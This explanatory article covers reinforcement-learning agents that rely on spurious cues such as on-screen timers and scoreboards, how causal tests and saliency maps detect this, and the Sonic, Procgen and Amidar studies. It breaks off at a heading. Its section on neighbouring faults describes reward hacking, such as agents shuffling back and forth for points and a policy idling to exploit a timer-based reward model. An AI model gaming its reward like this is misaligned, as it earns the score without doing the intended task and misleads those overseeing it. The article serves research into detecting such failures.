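# Agents that act on scoreboards, timers and other cues correlated with reward, and how to detect them

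## What it means for an agent to rely on the wrong cue

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a robot's workspace, and after each action it receives a number that scores the result. Training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. A well-known weakness of this method is that part of the agent's input may correlate with high scores throughout training but have no bearing on which action is right. A clock in the corner of a game screen can be such a cue. A dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes can cause the same problem when an agent learns by copying a human driver. An agent that has learned to act on the clock or the light does well for as long as the correlation holds.

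### Observations, policies and rewards

In a simple running game, a character moves from left to right through a level, jumps over pits and earns points for the distance covered. A timer in the top corner of the screen counts the seconds since the level began but has no effect on play.

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to reinforcement learning, distinguishes the state, which is a complete description of the world at one moment, from the observation, which may leave things out. In the running game, the state includes the character's position and speed and the location of every pit, including those off screen. The agent receives only the observation, which is the screen image, a grid of pixels, a few of which form the timer's digits. Its policy is the rule that turns each observation into an action, which here is either pressing the jump button or not. In most current work, the policy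 is a neural network, a long formula with many numbers that training adjusts.

The reward is the score that arrives after each step, in this game the points for new ground. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, gives the agent's aim as a policy π that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

V(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r_T is the reward at the last, and E is an average over the chance events in the game and in the policy's choices. The formula doesn't include the reasons for an action, so two policies that press the same buttons at the same moments get the same V, even if they depend on different pixels.

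Behavioural cloning trains an agent without using the reward. An expert plays the game while a recorder stores each screen image with the button the expert pressed. Training then fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the image, much as one trains a program to label photographs. Fitting a program to examples with known answers is called supervised learning, and learning from an expert's behaviour is called imitation learning. Here too, training judges the policy only by how well its predicted actions match the recorded ones.

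### The test for an artifact

Suppose the level has one pit and is the same on every run, and the character always runs at full speed. The character then reaches the pit when the timer reads 0:12. An agent can get a perfect run by jumping when a pit is just ahead or by jumping when the timer reads 0:12. Training contains only two of the four possible situations, the one where both cues are present and the one where neither is.

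| Pit just ahead? | Timer | Occurs in training? | Right action | Pit rule | Timer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0:12 | Yes | Jump | Jump | Jump |
| No | Other | Yes | Run on | Run on | Run on |
| Yes | Other | No | Jump | Jump | Run on |
| No | 0:12 | No | Run on | Run on | Jump |

A cue is any identifiable part of the observation that could influence the agent's choice, such as the pit or the timer. An artifact, such as the timer, is a cue that predicts reward or the expert's action in training, even though the right action does not depend on it once the rest of the state is known. A shortcut, such as the timer rule, is a learned rule that uses an artifact in place of the features that determine the right action. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) calls the same kind of timer in Sonic the Hedgehog an "artifact". In imitation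 learning, a nuisance variable is an observed variable that correlates with the expert's action without causing it, and causal confusion is the mistake of treating such a variable as a cause.

A cue is an artifact if changing it while the rest of the state stays fixed does not change the right action. Suppose a game character is at the edge of a pit, and we change only the clock, from 0:12 to 0:40. The right action is still to jump, so the clock is an artifact. If the agent jumps at 0:12 but not at 0:40, it relies on the clock.

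Such a change is formally called an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it within a causal model, where a function computes each variable's value from its causes. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. A policy responds to X if some intervention on X changes the policy's decision while all the background chance events stay the same.

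Setting a cue to a value can distinguish policies that behave identically when that value is only observed. In the training recordings, every image with the timer at 0:12 also shows a pit, so a policy that follows the pit and one that follows the timer both jump with probability 1 at that reading. If a tester sets the timer to 0:12 on flat ground, an intervention written do(timer = 0:12), the policy that follows the pit runs on and the one that follows the timer jumps. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) turns the same idea into a requirement on any predictor f. If X(z) is the input as it would have been had the cue taken the value z, "leaving all else fixed", then f(X(z)) should equal f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. Ordinary recordings never contain both members of such a pair, but testing is easier in a game than in most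 settings because a tester can edit the screen or the level to produce the missing image.

Whether a cue is an artifact depends on the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that when a task stops at a fixed time, the time remaining is part of the state, and without it the agent cannot distinguish situations that differ only in how long is left. In a game with such a limit, the clock is relevant because a reckless leap for a few more metres may be the right move with two seconds left but is foolish with sixty. The test must therefore change the real countdown along with its display. Changing only the displayed digits would show whether the policy responds to them, but not what the task requires, because the actual time limit would stay the same.

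Veitch and colleagues hold that the analyst must judge whether a dependence is "spurious" for a particular use. For example, an agent that will only ever play this one level from the same start loses nothing by following the clock.

### Why good scores do not reveal a shortcut

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (Everitt et al., 2019) calls an observation nonrequisite if the causal diagram shows that it carries no further information about the reward once the other observations and the action are known. According to the paper, an optimal decision "need not depend" on such an observation, but it still can. As long as the pit and the timer agree, a policy that follows the timer is also optimal, and the training reward cannot distinguish it from one that follows the pit.

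Machine learning programs are usually tested on data chosen at random and held out of training. This test detects memorization but not shortcuts, because the held-out data comes from the same source and contains the same coincidences. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with pictures of stars and moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, are always at the top left or bottom right. A program could sort these pictures by shape, by number of white pixels or by position, and any of these rules would get a perfect score on held-out pictures. The simple network they trained had learned to sort by position.

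D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors with equally good held-out scores. Which one it returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training. They distinguish this from structural failure, in which a predictor must use the misleading feature to get the best possible training score. Their medical example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had made around lesions they judged cancerous. Such marks may reflect information that is not in the picture. The running game would have the same problem if fog hid the pit until it was too late to jump. The timer would then be the only guide to the pit, so the top-scoring policy would have to use it, and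 more training on the same level could not change that.

When the rules earn the same reward, training often favours one of them. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to learn a stand-in for the intended objective when the stand-in is simpler to learn or gives more frequent feedback. A timer is plausibly the simpler feature, since its digits stay in one place on the screen while the pits move.

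In imitation learning, a policy that relies on a shortcut may have lower training and validation error on the expert's recordings than a sound policy, yet fail badly once it controls the robot or car, according to *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022). This is partly because the recordings come from the expert's run. Once the learned policy takes over, its own actions determine which observations come next. As Murphy explains, a policy with small errors on the expert's observations may make large errors on the observations it encounters itself.

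What can separate the rules is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. Move the pit, or start the clock at 0:05, and the two lower rows of the table begin to occur. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, state the condition in terms of probability. Let u stand for the factors that determine the right action and v for all the others. The opening for a shortcut exists when the two are not independent in training:

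p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) · p_train(v)

In the running game, u is the distance to the pit and v is the timer reading. If they were independent, every timer reading would occur at every distance from the pit, and the timer would predict nothing.

Song and colleagues describe the same situation across many levels. They write the observation in level θ as h(f(s), g_θ(s)), where s is the state and h combines the two parts into one image. The first part, f(s), depends on the state in the same way in every level, while the way g_θ(s) depends on it varies between levels. A policy can use either part on a single level, but only what it learned from f still holds on a new one. A policy that generalizes is therefore one whose actions stay the same when g_θ changes.

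A shift exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the link between the cue and what the cue predicts. Repainting the sky in the running game leaves the timer as reliable as before. Randomizing the size of the stars and moons breaks the rule that counts white pixels but not the rule that uses position. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a high score under one shift may be an accident and does not guarantee a reliable model. A low score does not identify the cue at fault. To find that cue, D'Amour and colleagues describe contrastive evaluations, which apply the hold-fixed-and-change test to individual examples by comparing the model's output on matched inputs that differ by one deliberate modification.

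### Two neighbouring faults

Agents also go wrong by exploiting a badly written reward, which is called reward hacking or specification gaming. Suppose the programmer of the running game gives a point for every step to the right and forgets to deduct one for every step to the left. An agent can then collect points endlessly by shuffling back and forth. Murphy gives a similar example of a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. These agents do earn the reward, so the shuffling agent's score stays high in a new level, whereas the agent that follows the timer falls into the first pit that comes at a different moment, and its score drops. Only the shuffling agent's reward needs repair, because the timer agent's reward was correct all along.

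The remaining fault is competent pursuit of the wrong goal, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. In a changed environment, the agent keeps its skills but behaves as though it were maximizing some other reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task. In its main example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it, skilfully avoiding obstacles while accumulating penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as a loss of capability.

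This fault overlaps heavily with reliance on an artifact, because "shortcut" describes what the policy depends on, while "goal misgeneralization" describes what the resulting behaviour looks like after the shift. Following the partner was a shortcut because the partner had predicted reward in training, and it looked like a goal because following someone takes skill. Jumping at 0:12 on flat ground, by contrast, doesn't look like the pursuit of any goal. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) draw a similar connection in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, where they say that causal confusion can prevent an agent from learning goal-directed behaviour and can also leave it with a wrong goal.

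The boundary between relying on the wrong cue and exploiting the reward is less settled. Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning, since a loophole in the reward is also an unintended route to success. Their use of the term is broader than the definition above, and it obscures whether the reward or the policy's dependence on its input needs fixing. The two faults do occur together in one setting, where the reward itself is learned. When nobody can write the reward down, developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts reward or human preference, and use its output as the reward for training a policy. Chen and colleagues describe the simplest failure, in which the true reward depends on a feature z₁ and not on z₂, but the two are correlated in the data and the network's predictions come to depend on z₂.

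In the running game, people might compare pairs of clips and prefer the one in which the character gets further. That clip also ends with a higher timer reading. A reward model that scores the timer would agree with nearly all the held-out comparisons, and a policy trained on it could learn to stand in a safe spot and let the clock run. The reward model has taken a shortcut, and the policy has exploited the reward it was given. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that has low test error but leads to poor behaviour when a policy optimizes it.

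### Three ways of catching the fault

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input affected a model's output. A saliency map displays these scores as a heat map over the screen, and a bright patch on the timer suggests that the policy uses the timer.

Ablation masks or removes a cue, such as a timer, while randomization gives it values unrelated to the task. Randomization can be used in training to prevent the agent from relying on the cue, or in testing to reveal whether it does. A crossed test pairs each task with the cue that accompanied a different task in training, so an agent that follows the cue behaves differently from one that follows the task.

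Causal imitation learning applies when a policy learns from an expert. It aims to identify which observed variables cause the expert's actions and to base the policy on those alone. The variables are identified using assumptions about the causal structure, further questions to the expert, or trials in the environment.

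## The scoreboard and timer in Sonic the Hedgehog

The running game above is a simplified version of a real case. Sonic the Hedgehog is a series of console games in which a character runs, jumps and rolls through levels full of pits and enemies, mostly from left to right. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark of 58 levels from three of the games, 47 for training and 11 for testing. The agent earns reward for moving right, scaled so that reaching the end of any level is worth 9,000 points. A scoreboard in the top left corner of the screen shows the score, the time since the level began and the number of rings collected.

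Song and colleagues trained agents on the 47 levels until they reached a reward of 5,000, then averaged their reward over various starting positions in the 11 unseen levels. They used two image-processing networks, NatureCNN and the deeper IMPALA. To see what the agents responded to, they blurred one patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. The resulting saliency maps highlighted the timer, along with clouds and other background textures.

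Two further experiments tested the effect of the scoreboard. Agents that saw only the scoreboard still reached a reward of 5,000 in training. Agents trained with the scoreboard blacked out did better on unseen levels than agents trained on the full screen. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

| Network | Test reward, scoreboard visible | Test reward, scoreboard blacked out | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
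| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 89 (8.5%) |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 120 (10.6%) |

### How strong the evidence is

The scoreboard-only result shows that the scoreboard holds enough information to earn 5,000 points on familiar levels, but an agent that sees the whole screen might still ignore the scoreboard. The result also doesn't isolate the timer's effect, because the agents could see the score and the ring count too. The ring count is relevant to playing well, not an artifact, because a character with no rings loses a life when an enemy hits it. How cautious the agent should be therefore depends on the count.

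The black rectangle gives better evidence, because it is an intervention and both networks improved. Song and colleagues report averages but not the number of runs. With one run in each condition, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 57 (40 × √2), so the gains of 89 and 120 could be partly luck. With five runs in each condition, the standard deviation would be about 25, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

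Either way, the effect is small. Training reward exceeded test reward by roughly 3,900 points, and hiding the scoreboard closed 2% to 3% of that gap. The comparison is rough, because a test run could start partway through a level, where less reward remains. Still, most of the shortfall on new levels probably had other causes, possibly including the clouds, which the agents could still see.

The direct test is to change only the timer. The saliency maps just approximate this test, because blurring the timer doesn't make it show a different time.

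It is also hard to tell how much skill a test reward of 1,052 represents. Nichol and colleagues report that four human players averaged 7,438 on the benchmark's test levels, though the players had an hour on each. An agent that presses buttons at random would also earn some reward whenever it drifted right, but Song and colleagues don't report how much. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) shows why that figure matters. Keshari trained agents on a small budget to play eight games from Procgen, a collection of games whose levels are generated by a program. On unseen levels, the agents clearly beat random play in only five of the eight games. In Heist, they scored 2.88 and random play scored 3.15, although longer training raised their score on the training levels to 6.94. If the Sonic agents were also close to random play on new levels, they had little skill there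 that the timer could have reduced.

### Why the clock predicts progress

The timer indicates where the agent is in the level only if the level unfolds the same way every time and the agent plays it the same way.

Sonic levels come close to the first condition, because every attempt begins from the same saved state. In a fully deterministic game, an agent can succeed without looking at the screen by replaying button presses that worked before. Nichol and colleagues tried to prevent this by delaying each action by one frame, a sixtieth of a second, with probability 0.25, but blind play still worked fairly well. Their program JERK, which ignores the screen and replays its most successful button sequences, averaged 1,904 points on the test levels with a million steps of practice on each, compared with 1,489 for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method, with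 the same practice. With a clock, a neural network can do much the same as JERK by learning which button to press at each reading.

However, an agent can't tell 47 levels apart by the timer alone. Each zone of the game has its own background textures, so an agent could recognize the zone from the textures and its place in the level from the timer. This strategy would fail badly in the test, because most test levels reuse a training zone's textures in a different layout. Song and colleagues did not test this combination. They explain the highlighted background by noting that clouds and textures move backward as the character moves forward, so they track progress much as the timer does.

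The second condition develops during training. An untrained agent that presses random buttons could be almost anywhere at 0:12. Once it has settled on one good route, it is in the same place at 0:12 on every attempt. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. The policy influences both what the agent observed earlier and what it observes next, which creates correlations between observations and rewards that the game itself does not contain.

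One of their examples, based on the Sonic result, is a grid that the agent must cross. The agent sees its location and the number of steps taken. It earns 1 point at the goal and loses 0.1 for stepping on a pink cell. If it moves at random, only its location predicts the reward at step 10. If it always takes the best route, the step count determines its location, so a policy that uses only the step count is optimal.

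The formal definition uses the intervention notation do(X = x). Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the policy uses. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same kind of inequality holds for predictions of the next Φ. On the left is the reward in those states with this value of Φ that the policy actually visits. The right side covers every state with that value, visited or not. In the grid, with Φ as the step count, the left side at step 10 is the reward for one particular cell. The right side could be the reward for any cell the agent can reach in ten steps.

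Suau and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small maze. A green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals at the far end earns 1 point. Reaching the wrong goal loses 1 point. Trained agents take the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. From then on they can infer the colour from their location, so they no longer need to remember the signal. The experimenters then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made agents slide from one route to the other. During training with PPO, reward in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agents settled on their two routes.

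To check the cause, they swapped the remembered signal, left the rest of the agent's input unchanged, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly affected the choice in a cell at the far end of the maze, so the agents had learned to use the right cue near the goals. By 100,000 steps, they had stopped using it there, while its effect at the start had grown.

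More varied experience helped. PPO learns only from the current policy's recent play, while DQN (deep Q-network) also learns from a store of past play. With a store of 100,000 steps, DQN did equally well with and without ice, but with only the latest 10,000 steps, its performance on ice declined. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones prevented a similar decline in PPO in this maze, but not in another where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

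*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) examines another remedy, which many methods already use. It scales each update by the advantage, A = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)), where Q is the expected future reward after action a in state s, and V is the average future reward over all the states that look the same to the policy. Suau proves that the advantage contains the factor 1 − P(s, a | Φ(s)). If one state and action make up 95% of the cases that look alike, this factor is 0.05, while for a rare case it is close to 1. This gives rare departures from the usual route more weight in training. In three small environments, agents trained with advantages still succeeded away from their usual route, but agents trained with Q alone did not. Advantages can't be a complete cure, since PPO normally uses them and still failed in the icy maze. Suau also found that batch size and the method of normalizing advantages can significantly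 affect which features the agent learns.

All of these environments are tiny, and Suau and colleagues don't settle how common the effect is in realistic ones. The Sonic result doesn't directly confirm the effect either, because their theory concerns an agent forced onto a new route in a familiar level, whereas Song and colleagues tested familiar habits in new levels. A closer test would be to force a Sonic agent off its usual route in a training level.

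### Many optimal policies on one level

In a real game, a new level changes both the layout and the scenery, and either could cause a low score there. Song and colleagues separate the two with the model h(f(s), g_θ(s)), where f(s) stands for things like the character, monsters and items, and g_θ(s) stands for backgrounds and textures. In this model, every level has the same rules and the same best action in each state, so a policy that does worse on a new level must have relied on g_θ.

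An invented example with two weights shows how this reliance arises. Let the state s be a single number and let the right action also be s. The agent observes the pair (s, ks), where k is +1 in some levels and −1 in others. Here f(s) = s and g(s) = ks. The policy is a weighted sum:

a = w₁s + w₂ks

On a single level, this policy is perfect whenever w₁ + kw₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) satisfy the condition, and so do (0, k) and every point on the line between them. Training picks one of these by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With half the average squared error as the loss, and E[s²] as the average of s², the slopes are

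∂L/∂w₁ = E[s²](w₁ + kw₂ − 1)
∂L/∂w₂ = k · E[s²](w₁ + kw₂ − 1)

The two slopes are always equal in size, so weights that start at zero grow at the same rate. With k = +1, E[s²] = 1 and a step size of ¼, they go from (0, 0) to (0.25, 0.25), then (0.375, 0.375), and approach (0.5, 0.5). For either sign of k, the result is (1/2, k/2). The policy is then perfect on its own level. When k flips, the two terms cancel:

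a = s/2 − s/2 = 0

The agent now outputs zero in every state. Training on both signs prevents this, because w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 1 are both true only when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

The starting weights matter too. With k = +1 and a start at (0.3, −0.3), gradient descent ends at (0.8, 0.2), which gives 0.6s after the flip, or 60% of the right action on the other level. The other policy gives 0 there, although both have zero training error.

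Flipping the sign of one cue between two levels removes all reliance on it, while adding levels with new scenery reduces reliance more slowly. Suppose each level sets its own irrelevant pixel to s and the other irrelevant pixels to zero. Every level then contributes to the weight on the relevant input, but only one level contributes to each pixel's weight. If all weights start at zero, the relevant weight grows m times as fast as each pixel's weight with m levels and ends at m/(m + 1). That is 1/2 for one level, 2/3 for two and 47/48 for 47. Song and colleagues derive the same fraction for a one-step control problem.

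Their main theoretical case is the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem. The state is a list of numbers, each new state is a linear function of the previous state and the action, and the cost to minimize is quadratic in both. The observation stacks two transformed copies of the state, W_c·s and W_θ·s. The matrix W_c is the same in every level, while W_θ is random for each. Neither loses information, and multiplying by the transpose undoes each one (W_cᵀW_c = W_θᵀW_θ = I). If the best action is P·s, then for any number α the policy

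a = α · P·W_cᵀ(W_c·s) + (1 − α) · P·W_θᵀ(W_θ·s)

also gives P·s, since the two terms reduce to αP·s and (1 − α)P·s. One level thus has infinitely many optimal policies. A new level has a different W_θ, so the second term no longer reduces in this way, and only the policy with α = 1 is right on every level.

In experiments on this problem, the gap between training and test cost grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. The exact formula for the one-step problem does not show this growth. Song and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the full problem's cost is not a simple bowl shape, so gradient descent tends to reach worse solutions.

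Adding layers to the network also reduced the gap, even though the extra layers did not let the policy express anything new. In another experiment, the networks saw only the output of g_θ, so they could succeed only by memorizing each level. NatureCNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50, and IMPALA could memorize 2 but not 5. A larger version of IMPALA could not memorize even 2, although it had the most weights. IMPALA's weaker memorization fits its higher test rewards in Sonic. However, the problem is easier in the model than in the game because the model keeps relevant and irrelevant inputs in separate, fixed places, so penalizing large weights in the first layer largely solves it. In Sonic, the background scrolls behind everything else.

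### When the time left matters

Blacking out the clock would be a mistake in some tasks. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* gives a minimal example called the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where waiting earns nothing. Jumping to state B earns 1 point, but the agent then loses a point for every further step in B and can't go back. The episode ends after T steps. The best plan is to wait for T − 1 steps and jump on the last. If T is more than 1, an agent without a clock can't do this, and its best policy is never to jump.

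In another example, a driver is stuck in a queue of cars, nine places from an exit. Only reaching the exit earns a reward. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one place with probability 50%. Overtaking does so with probability 80% but carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode. Overtaking is clearly better when the car is one place from the exit with a single step left, but waiting is better when there is plenty of time, because it is safe. Agents that received the remaining time learned to adapt to it, while agents without it learned a fixed mixture of safe and risky moves for each position.

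Each attempt in Sonic also has a time limit of 4,500 steps, about five minutes, and the benchmark's bonus for finishing shrinks from 1,000 points to zero over that period. A good player might therefore take more risks in the last few seconds. That habit would help on any level, so agents that used the timer mainly for this purpose should have lost reward on new levels when the scoreboard disappeared, but Song and colleagues' agents gained reward.

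Some time limits exist only to make training convenient. In a simulated task where a one-legged robot hops forward, an agent that was given the time left learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall over. This maximizes distance within the limit but is useless for a robot that has to keep going. For such tasks, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* recommends treating the time limit as an interruption. When time runs out, the training program adds an estimate of the reward that would have followed. A robot trained this way in 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps.

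### Later tests on generated levels

Experiments on Procgen showed that scenery can serve as a clock even when no timer is needed. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced this to the value function, which estimates future reward from the current situation. Many agents use the same network to compute the value and choose actions. In the game Ninja, reaching the goal earns 10 points, and later rewards count for less, so the value depends on how many steps remain.

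Two Ninja levels had opening scenes that were the same except for background patterns and wall colours. Moving right was the best action in both. A trained agent finished the level with the black background in 24 steps and the one with the blue background in 50, and it predicted a higher value at the start of the shorter one. The agent could have identified the shorter level only from the scenery. For agents trained on 200 levels, the predicted value rose almost in a straight line over the course of an episode, which requires information about the number of steps left. Agents trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern, and they did better on new levels.

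Raileanu and Fergus therefore gave the policy and the value separate networks, and trained the policy network to predict advantages instead of values. The average test score over Procgen's 16 games was 162.3, on a scale where PPO scores 100. They then tried to remove information about time from the policy network's internal features. They trained another network to predict from those features which of two frames came first, and trained the policy network to make that prediction as uncertain as possible. The score rose only to 163.7, with a standard deviation of about 6 for both methods. Either the first change had already removed most of the information about time, or that information had never caused much of the poor performance on new levels.

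Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how easily one can tell from the policy's features which training level the agent is playing. They write this quantity as I(Z; L), the mutual information between the features Z and the level L, which is zero when the features give no clue. They prove that

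generalization gap ≤ √( (2D² / |L|) · I(Z; L) )

where |L| is the number of training levels and D depends on the range of possible returns. In Procgen, giving PPO separate networks cut this information by 20% in the policy network and raised it by 35% in the value network. Because of the square root, a 20% cut lowers the limit on the gap by only about 11%. The information usually can't fall to zero, since a level that needs many jumps leaves a trace in the features of any policy that jumps at the right moments. It also misses part of what helps on new levels. Data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, improved test scores for all three training methods that Garcin and colleagues tried, but it hardly changed how much the features revealed about the level.

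## Planted hint pixels and the score in Amidar: two tests of saliency maps

Part of the evidence that agents relied on the timer in Sonic came from saliency maps. How far to trust these maps is hard to judge, because nobody can look up which pixels a trained network really uses. Two experiments on Atari games addressed this problem. In one, researchers planted a cue, so they knew what the maps should show. In the other, while the agent played, researchers changed a cue that the maps had already highlighted.

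### Blurring one patch at a time

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) introduced perturbation saliency maps, which are made by blurring one patch of the screen at a time. Song and colleagues later used a similar method on Sonic. The agent's network produces a number called a logit for each action, and the softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities. The network also produces a value, which estimates future reward.

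1. Run the network on the frame I and record the logits π(I) and the value V(I).
2. Make a copy A of the frame and blur all of it.
3. Pick a position (i, j) and blend the blurred copy into the original around that point:

   I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

   Here ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and M is a mask that is highest at (i, j) and fades with distance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
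4. Run the network again on I′. Earlier frames, which the agent may remember, stay as they were.
5. Compute the saliency of that position for the policy and for the value:

   S_π = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

   S_V = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

6. Move five pixels along and repeat until the positions cover the frame.

The double bars mean squaring the change in each logit and adding up the squares. On the 80 × 80 frames that Greydanus and colleagues used, the procedure takes about 256 extra runs of the network. They coloured the policy's map blue and the value's map red. They chose blurring because it only makes the ball's position less certain, while a grey square, the simplest way to hide something, adds edges and colours that were not in the frame.

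The formula can give a high score to part of an image even when blurring it has no effect on what the agent does. Suppose there are three actions with logits (2, 1, 0), which give the first action a probability of 67%. Blurring the ball changes the logits to (1, 1, 1), so the first action's probability drops to 33%, and S_π is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Blurring a cloud changes them to (3, 2, 1). The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so all the probabilities stay the same, yet S_π is ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, and the cloud is brighter on the map than the ball. Greydanus and colleagues used logits anyway because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did.

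Gradient saliency asks about much smaller changes. It takes the derivative of an output with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This is quick to compute, but Greydanus and colleagues object that the change in question need not look like anything that could happen in a game. Object saliency works with whole objects instead. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, paint over one object with the background colour and subtract:

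w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

Q is the expected future reward after action a, and s_o is the screen without the object. Unlike S_π, w has a sign, so it is negative for a ghost that lowers the expected reward and positive for a piece of fruit.

### An answer written on the screen

Greydanus and colleagues planted a shortcut to test whether their saliency maps could expose it. At the top of every frame, they lit one of a row of small boxes to show which action an expert agent was most likely to choose. They trained a new agent by behavioural cloning to predict the expert's policy from these frames, and trained a control agent the same way but with the boxes lit at random. The true hints are an artifact because the ball and paddle already determine the right move.

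After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level in three games, and the experimenters could not tell the agents with true hints from the control agents by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. The maps of the agents with true hints had bright patches on the hint boxes, and in some frames on the ball as well. The maps of the control agents highlighted objects such as the paddle, the ball and the bricks.

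The maps also helped non-experts. Thirty-one students watched both agents play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and judged which had the more robust strategy. After watching plain video, 11 chose the control agent and 15 chose the agent that followed hints. After seeing the maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 still chose the other, although the maps highlighted the boxes. Everyone saw the maps on the second viewing, so some of the improvement may have come from watching the same play twice.

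Greydanus and colleagues conclude that the method can "pinpoint regions that we already know to be important". That is a fair summary, but the experiment's main limitation is that it tested the method only on a region they already knew was important. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) points out that this was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps, and that they had inserted the feature themselves. They knew which strip of the screen to check and had a control agent for comparison. Someone auditing an unfamiliar agent has neither that knowledge nor a control agent, and has to decide whether a bright patch on a scoreboard or a brick wall is a fault.

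The planted cue was also very easy to find, because it showed the expert's likely action directly, in the same place in every frame and well away from most of the play. The timer in Sonic predicts the next button press much less reliably. The experiment therefore shows that the maps can reveal a very strong artifact, but not how weak an artifact can be before they miss it. Greydanus and colleagues also don't report the obvious test of lighting the box for a different action to see whether the agent takes it.

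### Changing the score in Amidar

Amidar is an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of tracks, earns points for covering each stretch of track for the first time, and dies on touching an enemy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, trained an agent on it with A2C (advantage actor-critic), which, like the method above, learns a policy and a value. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure throughout the game.

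The displayed score doesn't affect which way the agent should turn, so it looked like an artifact. Atrey and colleagues considered two explanations. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with more reward. Or it might have memorized a route, since Amidar unfolds the same way every time, and used the score to look up the next move, as a Sonic agent could use the timer.

They tested this in Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a program can set any part of the game's state. They changed the score in four ways and ran each version 50 times, recording the first 1,000 steps. Then they checked whether the reward and the score's saliency differed most from the unaltered game at the same steps. The table gives the correlation for each kind of map.

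| Intervention | What the score did | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Went back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not given |
| Random | Jumped to a number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | Stayed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Decreasing | Started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

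The agent lost reward to differing degrees under the interventions, usually because it died early. But the saliency of the score, averaged over a small box around the digits, followed nearly the same curve as in the unaltered game, regardless of what happened to the digits.

Atrey and colleagues write that the correlations for object saliency, 0.041 to 0.274, are insignificant for all but one intervention. But in their appendix, every intervention except the fixed score (p = 0.20) has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. This discrepancy does not matter much for the argument, because even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation (0.274² ≈ 0.075), and the p-values are too small because successive steps of one game are not independent observations. Some of the correlation could also come from how the experimenters handled early deaths. When an agent died early,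 they froze its reward and set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps, so both fell below the original curve.

### Dependence without an explanation

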